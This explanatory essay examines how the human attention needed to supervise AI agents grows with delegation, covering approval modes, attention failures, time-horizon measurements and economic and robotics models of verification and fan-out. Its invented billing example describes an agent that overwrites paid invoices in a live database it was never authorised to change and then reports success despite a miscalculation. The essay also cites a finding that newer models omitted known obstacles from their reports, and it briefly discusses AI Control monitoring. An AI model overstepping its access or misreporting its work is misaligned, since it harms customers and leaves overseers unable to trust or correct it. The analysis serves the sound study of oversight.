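# Supervising AI agents: how the burden on human attention grows as people delegate work

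## What supervising an AI agent involves

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act over several steps, for example by running code, editing files or sending messages. A person sets the goal, and the agent's language model produces an action, receives the result, and uses it to produce the next action, until the task ends or something stops it. Supervising an agent means instructing it, following its work, approving or refusing some of its actions, and checking and correcting its output. The oversight burden is the human time and attention this takes. Whether delegation is worthwhile depends on how that burden grows as people hand longer tasks to more agents at once.

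Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes agents from ordinary software by saying that a process executes a program, while an agent pursues a goal. He defines an agent by four parts, written (G, Π, M, E): a goal; a "policy generator" that works out courses of action while the agent runs; a memory that persists between interactions; and an interface to the environment, made up of the actions the agent can take and the observations it receives. The policy generator makes the supervisor's job hard. An engineer can inspect and test a conventional program before anyone relies on it, because the rule that determines its responses already exists. An agent works out its course of action only after someone sets the task, so a supervisor has to do some of the inspecting during or after the run.

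### One task, from instruction to result

Suppose a company sells monthly subscriptions and, under its contract, a new price applies from the day a customer changes plan. A customer on a $30 plan moves to a $60 plan on 11 June. June has 30 days, so the plans cost $1 and $2 a day. The customer owes ten days at $1 and twenty at $2, or $50 in total. The billing program charges $51 because it counts 11 June under both plans.

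An engineer asks an agent to find out why customers who change plans mid-month pay too much, and to fix it. The agent can access the company's code, a test copy of the billing database and, because nobody remembered to block access, the live database. Foster distinguishes capability from authority, since an agent may be able to delete a database that nobody has authorised it to delete. In the one-line instruction, the engineer didn't specify which plan applies on the day of the change or whether the agent may alter old invoices.

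The agent finds the double count and proposes a plan. It would count the day of the change once, add an automatic test, recalculate June's invoices to confirm the fix, and open a pull request, a proposed change to shared software that colleagues review before anyone merges it.

The agent mistakenly assigns 11 June to the old plan, so the customer pays for eleven days at $1 and nineteen at $2, or $49. The company now loses the dollar that the customer used to lose. The new test misses this because it checks only that the billed days add up to 30, and they do. Then, to confirm the fix, the agent runs the recalculation on the live database and overwrites invoices that customers have already paid. Neither mistake produces an error message.

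### Where a person can step in

The minutes in what follows are guesses for this one invented job, and so are the judgements about which error each check would catch.

With plan approval, the engineer approves or rejects the agent's plan before work begins. This takes one sitting, perhaps five minutes, and can catch a misunderstood goal or a job that has grown too large. A step such as "Recalculate June's invoices" should prompt her to ask which database. But she would have no reason to object to "Count the day of the change once", because the mistake is in a detail the plan doesn't specify. The agent may also depart from the plan when something unexpected first happens. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper on human oversight, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would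 do.

Step approval requires her to approve individual actions before the agent takes them, so she sees the live-database command while she can still refuse it. But it demands a lot of her attention. If the run has 80 actions that need approval and she gives each one 15 seconds, she spends 20 minutes reading, and because the requests are scattered over the whole run, she gets little else done in between. She also sees only one action at a time, and the edit that puts 11 June under the old plan looks as reasonable as the correct edit would. Foster describes agent failures in which a series of decisions, each sensible alone, compounds into a bad outcome, and that pattern is hard to notice when she approves decisions one at a time.

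Designers can cut the number of requests. Mitchell and colleagues list "action gating", which requires explicit verification before a consequential step, and "bounded autonomy", which fixes in advance what the agent may do without approval. Most actions then go through, and a few reach the engineer by escalation, in which an agent or an automatic filter passes a decision to a person. According to Foster, an escalation rule has to balance the disruption of interrupting the engineer against the risk of an irreversible error. Any sensible rule would escalate a command that overwrites paid invoices, but the filter may misclassify the command and let it through if it is in a script called "check_june". Foster also suggests enforcing important prohibitions outside the agent, so that the live database rejects its changes whatever the model proposes. This takes less of the engineer's attention, but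 someone has to think of it beforehand.

A checkpoint is a point within a task at which the agent stops so that the person can check the work so far. If the agent stops after the code change and before the recalculation, the engineer can work out one invoice by hand, get $50, and see that the screen shows $49. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar approach called batch review, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and then presents all its changes together, so that the reviewer can judge related actions side by side. Checkpoints interrupt the engineer less often than step approval does, but each one takes more effort because she has to reconstruct what the agent was doing, and why, before she can judge the work. Their placement matters a good deal, because she reviews the actions between two checkpoints only after the agent has taken them.

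With interruption, the engineer decides when to step in, and she stops the agent mid-run because something looks wrong. This requires her to watch continuously, which takes as long as the run does. Mitchell and colleagues also note that agents produce actions and text faster than people can meaningfully review them. The recalculation, for example, might finish in four seconds. Interruption suits slow mistakes, such as an agent starting to rewrite the whole billing program when it only needed to change one line.

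In end review the engineer checks only the finished result. This is the easiest form of supervision to fit into a day, since she can do other work until the pull request arrives. She can read a one-line change in a minute, but to establish that it is right she has to find the contract and work out an invoice by hand. That effort is the verification cost, which is what it takes, mostly in skilled human time, to establish that a piece of work is right. She is tempted to skip the check because the test passes. The research on developers and plans that Mitchell and colleagues cite also found that developers assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

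The pull request does not show the damage to the live database. She would learn of it only from the log or the agent's summary, and agents leave things out of their summaries. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the safety documentation for two recent OpenAI models, Zvi quotes the company's finding that both were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

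### Four ways in which attention fails

All of these arrangements assume that the engineer is paying attention when her turn comes. She may not be, for reasons that are easy to confuse because each can lead her to miss the same bad command.

Automation complacency occurs when people monitor a machine less because it usually works, and so notice its failures late or not at all. For example, an engineer might stop checking an agent's log after forty runs without errors. If the agent then overwrites invoices on the next run, she might not find out until a customer tells her.

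Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on its lack of warnings, instead of checking the evidence oneself. It can occur even when the machine has no long record of success. For example, an agent's summary might assign 11 June to the old plan while the contract, open in another window, assigns it to the new one. A supervisor who accepts the summary without checking the contract shows automation bias. She would make the same mistake if she took the lack of a warning from an automatic checker as proof that the summary was correct.

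People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch, an effect called vigilance decrement. An engineer monitoring an agent's log would spot a command sent to the live database in the tenth minute but miss it in the ninetieth. This can happen even if she fully intends to catch anything odd and thoroughly distrusts the agent.

Repeated requests for approval cause approval fatigue, in which the person supervising an agent drifts into approving requests without reading them. By the sixtieth request, she may be pressing "yes" while half-reading her email, and not notice that this command runs on a live database.

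The distinctions matter because the remedies ought to differ. A break should help with the vigilance decrement but not with complacency built up over forty good runs. Fewer requests should relieve approval fatigue, but an agent that rarely asks for anything also seems to need little watching, which is how complacency starts.

### How long agents can work unattended

How much of this an engineer faces depends on how much an agent can do between checks. The usual measure is the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a chart the evaluation nonprofit updates as it tests new models, defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent should complete half the time. The testers time skilled people on most of the tasks, fit a logistic curve for each agent that predicts success from the human time, and find where the curve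 crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes. By early 2026 the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, although Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

An interval that wide means the test set had too few long tasks. Even after METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took a person eight hours or longer. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

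Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the next round in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on work that required judgement than on coding. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a human about one work week. That figure is third-hand and deserves some caution.

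METR states that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can act alone, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent could therefore hand the engineer two working days' worth of human labour within an afternoon, with roughly even odds of being wrong. She also can't tell from a task's length which jobs to worry about. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

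The test tasks are also tidier than the billing fault, because they are self-contained and well specified, and they can be scored automatically. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, which would include clicking through a billing website. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed on their own 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in the company's research work, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success there drops below 50% for tasks of a few hours, far short of a week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data from OpenAI and Google as evidence that the benchmark charts badly overstate what agents can do in real work. His view seems more accurate than the charts for planning supervision, though OpenAI's rates depend on which tasks its researchers choose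 to delegate, and that choice may change as the models improve.

People still delegate a great deal despite shorter horizons. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian trade-press summary of the OpenAI report, says that agents do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, or about 46 hours, up from 0.5 eight-hour days. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least sixteen. Staff at an AI company are hardly typical users, but anyone running sixteen agents that each need one decision every ten minutes would have to make a decision about every 37 seconds. The number of agents that one person can keep usefully at work is called fan-out. Beyond that number, the supervisor has to choose which agents to leave unwatched.

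### Two claims and the evidence for them

The case for working this way depends on the claims that people using agents can attend to and remember more than people alone, and that a human supervisor makes the work safe.

For the first claim to hold, supervision has to take less attention than delegation frees. Say the engineer would need *h* hours to fix the fault herself, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and supervising it takes *s* hours whether or not it succeeds. If she notices every failure and then does the job from scratch, delegation takes her *s* + (1 − *p*)*h* hours on average, which is less than *h* only when *s* < *ph*. For a three-hour task at OpenAI's 46%, she would have to spend less than about 83 minutes in total on instructing, approving and checking. Delegation saves more time if she can reuse parts of a failed attempt, but an overwritten database can eliminate the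 saving. The effect on memory is harder to measure. The agent's log may hold every step, but when a customer disputes a bill six months later, an engineer who only approved the fix may not remember how the program counts days, or that there is anything to look up.

The second claim depends on the catch rate, the share of faulty or dangerous items that a reviewer stops, and on whether she sees them before they cause harm. Mitchell and colleagues argue that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that extended use of agents erodes the skills that supervising requires. They rely on other people's findings, many of them about earlier kinds of automation, so the claim about skills still needs to be tested on agents. Both claims also depend on how the engineer spends her time. Working through an invoice by hand makes her more likely to catch the $49 but reduces the time the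 agent saves her.

Several kinds of evidence help explain what supervising an AI agent involves, and each has limits. Theory can show what follows if attention is limited and checking takes time and effort, but not whether engineers behave as the model assumes. Experimenters can test causes by planting a known error, randomly assigning people to different forms of supervision, and counting who catches it. However, their sessions are often too short for people to become complacent after many runs without errors. Usage records cover what large numbers of people did, including how often they approved actions, but usually not whether those actions deserved approval. Surveys can measure tiredness and overload, which logs don't record, though they rely on people's estimates of their own time and vigilance. Case reports can trace one failure through every missed chance to stop it. They can't give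 a failure rate, because people rarely write up the cases in which an engineer read a command and refused it.

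## Economic theory of attention, delegation and checking

Delegating a job to an AI agent saves time only if supervising the agent takes less attention than doing the job. Herbert Simon made the general version of this argument in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971). He thought that an organisation with plenty of information runs short of attention, and that most of the cost of information falls on whoever receives it. Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) reproduces his suggestion that readers work out what the *New York Times* costs them, including the time they spend reading it.

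Simon argued that an information system, which could be a computer or a new department, relieves everyone else's attention "only if it absorbs more information previously received by others than it produces". *Information and Attention*, a commentary on the essay, gives the two ways he thought a system could do this. It can receive and store material that people would otherwise have to take in, or it can turn its input into output that needs fewer hours of attention. Simon wanted designers to start by asking how much information a system would keep away from people, instead of what information it would supply.

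Suppose an agent reads 200 documents that would each take a lawyer ten minutes, and returns one page that she reads in three minutes. If she would otherwise have read all 200, she saves about 33 hours. But under Simon's test, only information that somebody previously received counts. If she would have read only the ten most promising documents, she saves 97 minutes. If she would have read none, the page adds three minutes to her day, though it may be well worth reading.

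If the agent returns 200 pages, she needs ten hours to read them at the same pace. That is 23 hours less than reading everything, but more than eight hours longer than reading the ten documents she would really have read. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, quotes Simon's example of a Foreign Office whose teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The office bought much faster line printers, and apparently nobody asked whether the officials, including the Foreign Minister, could handle the output.

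Even the single page passes the test only if the lawyer can rely on it. If she opens 20 of the documents to check it, she spends 203 minutes, about twice what her own ten documents would have taken. So the time counted for the output has to include checking it as well as reading it. Simon's remedy for people who argue faster than anyone can refute them was his father's rule never to sign while the salesman is in the room. An engineer who reads an agent's plan in the afternoon and approves it the next morning is following the same rule, though the agent sits idle in the meantime.

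### Memory kept outside the head

The other way a system can save attention is by storing information, and an agent's records might serve as the supervisor's memory. In the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term transactive memory for the way couples and teams divide up the work of remembering. One partner knows when the car insurance runs out, and the other only has to know whom to ask. Together they remember more than either could alone, as long as each knows roughly what the other knows. Wegner, Erber and Raymond (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, found that dating couples remembered more than pairs of strangers when the pairs divided the material as they liked, but less when the experimenters assigned each person topics to remember. Learning what a partner knows seems to take long acquaintance, and an engineer who opens a new agent session every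 morning has little of that.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he learns in a notebook and looks up the address of a museum there. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for other people, so its entries count among his beliefs. They point to four features of the case: Otto always has the notebook with him, can get at the information easily, trusts it automatically when he reads it, and consciously endorsed each entry at some point in the past. They are less sure that past endorsement is necessary.

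An agent's log is easy to access, but it doesn't meet the other conditions well. The engineer never endorsed most of the entries, since the agent wrote them while she was doing something else. The condition of automatic trust is a bigger problem, because a supervisor who meets it is showing automation bias. If she checks the entries first, she can reasonably treat them as her own memory afterwards, but she has then used the attention that the log was supposed to save. The memory argument therefore works for records whose contents she knows in outline and can judge when she retrieves them.

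Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, the best-known critics of Clark and Chalmers, object that a close connection between a person and a resource doesn't make the resource part of the person's mind. An objection that the political scientist Karl Deutsch made to Simon, in the discussion of Simon's talk, matters more for supervision. As Caulfield reports it, Deutsch divided attention into several operations, including recognising what deserves notice, interpreting it and learning from the response, and these draw on memory. Someone who discards too much of the past loses the means to interpret what is new. So the engineer who no longer remembers the billing rule may see nothing odd in $49, even with the rule in the agent's files.

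Deutsch proposed some redundancy, with several people holding the same knowledge so that it can't be lost at a single bottleneck. This duplication uses more of the organisation's memory and conflicts with Simon's wish to keep as much information as possible away from people.

### How many workers one manager can help

Attention also limits how many workers a manager can support. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) explains why firms have managers by assuming that it is hard to match a problem with someone who can solve it. In the paper's model, production workers learn to solve the common, easy problems and pass up only the ones they can't solve, so specialists spend their time on the exceptions.

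Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a two-layer version of this model with a simple formula for the manager's span, the number of workers she can support. Each worker takes on one problem per unit of time and can solve a share *z* of the problems that come up. Each request for help takes *h* units of the manager's time, whether or not she turns out to know the answer. She has one unit of time, so her span *n* satisfies

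*h* × *n* × (1 − *z*) = 1.

If the unit of time is an eight-hour day, a request that takes 0.2 units takes 96 minutes. If workers refer 5% of their problems, the manager's span is 1 / (0.2 × 0.05) = 100. Those 100 workers send her five requests a day, which fill her eight hours exactly.

Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that can do anything a person with the same knowledge can do. Firms can run as many copies as their computing power allows, and the economists assume there is enough of it that human time is the scarcer resource. When agents know about as much as the people who used to do routine work, some of those people move into problem-solving, and the most knowledgeable people move to supervising agents. The people still doing routine work get help from less knowledgeable people than before and become less productive.

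A manager's team can shrink when she supervises agents instead of people. Ide and Talamàs illustrate their model with agents that solve 42.5% of problems, requests for help that each take half a unit of a manager's time, and human knowledge spread evenly from none to complete. In this example, the most knowledgeable manager supports about 3.5 agents, compared with about 8.5 people before AI, because the best human workers needed help less often than the agents do. She still earns more, since agents are cheap to hire. The least knowledgeable people lose from agents this weak, but gain once agents are good enough to give useful advice. Total output is higher when agents can work on their own than when firms may use them only as advisers.

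These results assume that workers know when to ask for help. In the model, a worker who can't solve a problem recognizes this and refers it to the manager, but the agent that billed 11 June at the wrong rate reported success. If agents don't report their failures, the manager has to inspect every task. Each inspection takes 0.1 units of her time, or 48 minutes, so her span is 1 / 0.1 = 10, or slightly less if she also fixes the errors she finds.

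More capable agents widen the difference. If the failure rate falls from 5% to 1%, a manager who is told about every failure can support 500 agents instead of 100, while one who has to inspect everything can still support only 10. The second manager would have to inspect each task in under five minutes to support 100. A manager has much less work with an agent that fails 5% of the time and reports every failure than with one that fails 1% of the time and reports none. This is why OpenAI's finding that its newer models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports matters.

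These numbers count tasks per day, so the number of agents falls again when agents work faster. If an agent finishes a day's task in an hour and then starts another, a hundred tasks keep 12 or 13 agents busy, and ten tasks keep just over one busy. The formula also leaves out when requests arrive, which matters in models based on neglect time, or how long an agent works well unattended.

Ide and Talamàs also assume that everyone, human or AI, can be ranked on one scale, so the manager can solve every problem her agents can and more. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and lets people and machines each solve problems that the other can't. By combining their knowledge, they can solve some problems that neither could alone. Human time still limits how many such teams can form. But the manager may now have to inspect work she couldn't have done herself, and there is no reason to expect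 that to take 48 minutes.

These models can undervalue inspection because they count a failed task as zero rather than as a loss. Suppose agents solve 95% of problems and a manager who can solve 99% inspects ten tasks a day. She raises the expected number of successes from 9.5 to at most 9.9, a gain of 0.4, when she could have added 0.99 by doing a task of her own. By this measure, inspection is the worse use of her time. A wrong invoice can cost a company far more than a missing one, however, so the decision to check has to account for that loss.

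### When a check is worth its cost

Checking a piece of work pays when

probability of an error × loss from the error × catch rate > cost of the review.

The left side is the expected loss that the review prevents. For example, if 1% of an agent's changes contain an error that costs $2,000, and a reviewer catches 80% of those errors, a review is worth up to 0.01 × $2,000 × 0.8 = $16, which pays for ten minutes of an engineer's time at $96 an hour. If the reviewer catches only 15% of the errors, the review is worth $3, or less than two minutes. So a firm that budgets for review without measuring its reviewers' catch rate may be overpaying by a factor of five.

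The rule assumes that the reviewer catches the error in time to prevent the whole loss and never holds up good work by mistake. It also treats the catch rate as fixed, although it normally depends on how long she looks. Say her first two minutes catch half of the errors, which is worth $10 and costs $3.20, and the next eight raise the catch rate to 80%, which is worth another $6 and costs $12.80. The full ten-minute review breaks even, while a two-minute review gains $6.80. She should keep looking only as long as each extra minute prevents more loss than it costs.

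An average error rate also doesn't show which changes are most worth reviewing. Suppose nine in ten changes have an error rate of 0.1%, and the tenth has a rate of 9.1% because it touches live data. The overall rate is still 1%, but if reviewers catch 80% of errors, reviewing an ordinary change is worth $1.60 and reviewing a risky one is worth about $146. This difference is the economic case for escalation, which depends on someone being able to tell the two kinds of change apart beforehand.

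Better agents make all this harder, which I think is the least appreciated feature of the rule. As errors become rarer, each review is worth less, and reviewers may also catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, because people tend to miss rare faults. The budget for checking then falls faster than the error rate. That can be right when the loss is $2,000, but it's much less comfortable when the loss is a deleted customer database and nobody has a good estimate of its probability.

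The rule also doesn't specify whose loss to count. If the company bears a quarter of the $2,000 loss and its customers bear the rest, the company will rationally pay for $4 of review instead of $16.

### Cheap execution and scarce verification

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend this conflict of interest to a whole economy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work.) They argue that as agents become cheap, growth comes to depend on people's ability to check what agents have done.

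They give every task two costs. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

wage × feedback delay ÷ experience,

where the feedback delay is how long the truth about an outcome takes to emerge: milliseconds for a compiler error, years for a venture capital investment. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often anticipate an outcome without waiting for it. A firm automates a task when an agent costs less than the human wage, and it can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than a budget, *B*. These two thresholds divide all tasks into four zones.

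| | Verification costs less than *B* | Verification costs more than *B* |
|---|---|---|
| **An agent costs less than a person** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **An agent costs more than a person** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The verifiable share is the share of tasks in the safe industrial zone. Suppose agents are the cheaper option for half of all tasks, and people can afford to verify 40% of tasks, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. Then 20% of tasks are safe to automate and 30% are in the runaway risk zone. If computing power doubles and agents become the cheaper option for every task, the safe zone grows to 40% and the risk zone to 60%. Catalini and colleagues track this danger with a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. In the example, the gap rises from 10% to 60%, so it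 initially understates the share of tasks at risk, which is 30%. They acknowledge that the gap can be negative when people can check many tasks that agents can't yet do.

They expect firms to use agents in the risk zone anyway, because a firm gets the whole saving from automation but bears only part of the damage when unchecked work goes wrong. Verification also produces tools and precedents that help other firms, which is another reason each firm does too little of it. In their model, the damage equals the amount of agent labour, times the share of it that nobody can verify, times the degree to which agents have drifted from what people intended. With 1,000 units of agent labour, 60% of it unverifiable, and agents that are 10% out of line, 60 units go into work that only looks productive. Strict liability or compulsory insurance would make the firm bear more of the loss and so raise *B*.

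I trust the formula for verification costs least. It counts the whole feedback delay as the expert's working time, on the grounds that she remains responsible until the outcome is known. That may be reasonable for someone who insures the result, but it overstates the cost of a reviewer who reads an investment memo for an hour and then does other work for five years. The effect of experience is also uncertain. With a fixed wage, verification is less expensive when more experienced people do it. Catalini and colleagues also consider wages that rise faster than experience, which makes verification by more experienced people more expensive. Whether experience raises or lowers the cost therefore depends on a wage pattern that they assume and do not estimate.

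They expect experience to become scarcer in any case, because juniors learn to judge work by doing it and firms are giving that work to agents. Experts' corrections also become training data for the next agents. Both mechanisms are plausible, but we need experiments, not just the model, to show that people lose skills.

### Whether checking has to take human time

The bottleneck exists only if verification stays tied to human hours while the number of agents grows. To some extent, Catalini and colleagues make this true by definition. They count a check as execution, not verification, once someone has turned it into a measurement, such as a unit test that a program passes or fails. A firm that automated 95% of its checks would, in their terms, still depend on human verification for the other 5%. This definition is reasonable, but it means we can't use the model to work out how many hours the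 remaining checks take, or whether those hours grow with the number of agents.

The demands on human attention may not grow by much where checking is far easier than doing. Catalini and colleagues mention mathematical proofs and protein folding, where a person can establish that an answer is right without knowing how the AI found it. In the billing example, an engineer could spend ten hours writing a second, independent calculation from the contract and run it on every change the agent makes. She would still have to read the contract correctly, but only once, and over 1,000 changes the ten hours come to 36 seconds per change.

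Catalini and colleagues describe using another AI to save the remaining hours of checking as an illusion. They agree that AI checking would be cheap and that a firm's records would show more of its work as verified. But they argue that an agent and a checker with the same architecture or training share blind spots, so the checker will tend to accept the plausible mistakes that the agent tends to make. They represent this with a penalty, whose size is also an assumption, that makes agents drift from human intentions much faster under AI checking than under human checking.

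For much of the work at issue, an AI check should be compared with no check, because human checking is too expensive to do at all in the runaway risk zone. Even a checker with serious blind spots can be better than none. In the earlier example of changes with a 1% error rate, suppose the AI checker misses half of the errors because it shares the agent's blind spot, and catches 80% of the others. It then catches 40% of all errors and leaves an error rate of 0.6%. By the rule above, the check is worth up to $8 per change, and it might cost a few cents.

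The AI check does harm when the firm uses it to replace a person who caught more errors. A human reviewer with an 80% catch rate would have left errors in 0.2% of changes, so replacing her triples the rate. If she stays and reviews what the AI has passed, the rate could fall to 0.12%, though probably not quite that far, because errors that survive one check are likely to be more convincing. Her review would also be worth at most $9.60, down from $16, so the firm will be under pressure to drop it. I think Catalini and colleagues are right to worry about that pressure, but their argument supports keeping human checks where they work, not a general rule against AI checks.

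Other researchers have looked for ways to reduce the effect of shared blind spots. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, so that each has a reason to point out flaws the judge would have missed. The human still decides, but on a much smaller question. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) tested having a weaker, more trusted model score a stronger model's code for suspiciousness, with people auditing a limited number of the highest-scoring cases. This aims to direct scarce human time to where errors are most likely, but it works only to the extent that the weaker model can recognise what the stronger one has done wrong.

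## Models of how many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers wanted one person to operate several robots at once, so they built their models around how long a robot can work without the operator's attention. Garicano's model of a manager's span leaves out the equivalent interval for workers. The researchers called the number of robots one person can operate at once "fan-out", and most of their reasoning also applies to AI agents.

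### Fan-out

In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, assumed that a robot becomes less effective the longer its operator ignores it. Its neglect time is how long it takes to fall below an acceptable level, and its interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it. Suppose an agent works well for 45 minutes unattended and then needs 5 minutes from an engineer. It takes 5 minutes out of every 50, or a tenth of her time, so she can run ten such agents:

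fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = 1 + neglect time ÷ interaction time.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) explains the "plus one" by counting how many interactions fit into one robot's neglect time. Nine five-minute interactions fit into 45 minutes, so the engineer can attend to nine other agents before the original one needs her again. To keep sixteen agents going, as more than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers did by mid-October, each would have to run for 75 minutes at a time without her attention.

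*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) replaced neglect time with activity time, the time a robot makes progress after a command, whether or not anyone is watching, and divided it by interaction time. The "plus one" then applies only if the machine keeps working during the interaction, as a car does while someone steers it. A factory robot stands still while someone sets it up, and a coding agent usually waits while an engineer reads its output. So an engineer with ten agents in rotation has nine working and one waiting for her to finish reading.

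A high fan-out isn't always an advantage. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can have a longer neglect time simply because it moves more slowly. Conversely, if an agent finishes the same job in 15 minutes instead of 45, fan-out falls from 10 to 4, but the engineer still handles twelve jobs an hour.

Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of agents. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: looking over all the robots to choose one, remembering what that robot was doing, working out what it should do next, and giving the command. Choosing and remembering take longer when there are more robots. If every additional agent adds half a minute to each interaction, the engineer can run between six and seven agents instead of ten.

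Attempts to lengthen the neglect time can have the same effect. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that reasons well on its own but accepts instructions only in formal logic, so its operator spends more time writing instructions than she saves. An engineer who writes a ten-page specification so that an agent can run all afternoon may also spend more time than she saves. There may also be too little separate work to divide. A second robot doesn't help if there is only one target to reach, and robots that start in the same corner get in each other's way, as agents editing the same files might.

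### When review grows with the work

In the robot experiments, an operator could see on a map whether a robot had reached its target. An engineer has to check whether an agent's work is right, and that checking counts as interaction time. If she needs 20 minutes to review each 45-minute run, on top of 5 minutes to give instructions, her fan-out falls from 10 to 2.8.

Longer runs seem like the obvious remedy, but they help very little if the review grows with the work.

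| Agent works alone for | Engineer's time per run | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 5 minutes of instructions | 10 |
| 45 minutes | 5 of instructions, 20 of review | 2.8 |
| 90 minutes | 5 of instructions, 40 of review | 3.0 |
| 90 minutes | 5 of instructions, 20 of review | 4.6 |
| 45 minutes | 5 of instructions, 10 of review | 4.0 |

Doubling both the run and the review raises fan-out only from 2.8 to 3.0, because she saves only one set of instructions. As long as review time grows in proportion to the run, fan-out stays below 1 + 45 ÷ 20 = 3.25, however long the runs become. Halving the review of a 45-minute run raises fan-out more than any such increase in length.

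Runs of 90 minutes let one person supervise more agents if each review still takes 20 minutes. That might happen when an automatic test can check most of the work, for example by independently calculating every customer's bill. It is less likely when the supervisor has to read everything the agent wrote. So the fact that agents can complete longer tasks doesn't necessarily mean that one person can supervise more of them.

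### Queues and lost track

An agent that needs its supervisor may have to wait for her. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) describes waiting times that researchers have added to estimates of fan-out. A robot may wait in a queue while the operator deals with other robots, during the interaction itself, or because the operator has lost situation awareness (her grasp of what is going on) and hasn't noticed that it needs her.

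A simple way to include these waits is to add them to the interaction time. If each agent waits four minutes per run, a fan-out of 10 becomes 1 + 45 ÷ 9 = 6. This treats a minute of an agent's time as equal to a minute of the engineer's. That makes sense for an aircraft that may run out of fuel, but making a software agent wait usually does almost no harm.

Remembering what an agent was doing, by contrast, takes the engineer's own time. If she needs three minutes for this before the five minutes of useful work, the interaction takes eight minutes and her fan-out is 6.6. Crandall and Cummings's test software displayed a warning beside any robot that had reached its goal or needed help with an object, so the operator had less to keep track of. A similar display would help with agents that stop and ask, but not with one that has made a mistake and reported success.

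Queues form even when the engineer has just enough time, on average, for all her agents. Ten agents that each ran for exactly 45 minutes and then needed exactly 5 minutes of her attention could take turns without waiting. If both times instead vary randomly around those averages, following the exponential distribution common in queueing theory, several agents sometimes need her at once and at other times none do. An agent then waits an average of ten minutes each time it needs her, and she is busy 83% of the time, handling ten interactions an hour instead of twelve.

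With fifteen agents, the supervisor is busy 98% of the time and handles almost twelve interactions an hour, but the average wait rises to 27 minutes. This may explain why robotics studies seem to disagree about fan-out. Crandall and colleagues describe it as an upper limit on team size. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* (Mau, 2007) found that when task lengths vary, the largest manageable team is at least as big as fan-out and sometimes bigger. Extra agents fill the supervisor's idle time, so whether they are worth having depends on whether the waits matter and whether she can review carefully for hours without a break.

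The order of her work matters too. Mau's simulated teams lost less time when the operator prioritized tasks that would let robots return to working alone sooner. An engineer who follows this advice answers an agent's one-minute question before she starts a 25-minute review. Crandall and colleagues add that in a mixed team, each robot's neglect time has to be long enough for the operator to deal with the others. Even two agents can therefore be a poor combination if one needs an answer every ten minutes and the other's work takes 25 minutes to review.

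### What the supervisor believes about the agent

Fan-out also depends on how long the supervisor thinks she can leave an agent alone. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by placing a simulated robot at a random location, giving it a goal and timing it until it reached the goal or stopped making progress. These times were consistently longer than those in actual use. Videos showed people redirecting robots that were heading for a dead end, and setting short goals because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones.

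*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by splitting neglect time into how long a robot can operate by itself and how long the person estimates that it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between ability and estimate widens. In the study, the two most common earlier models overestimated fan-out, and the new model was more accurate.

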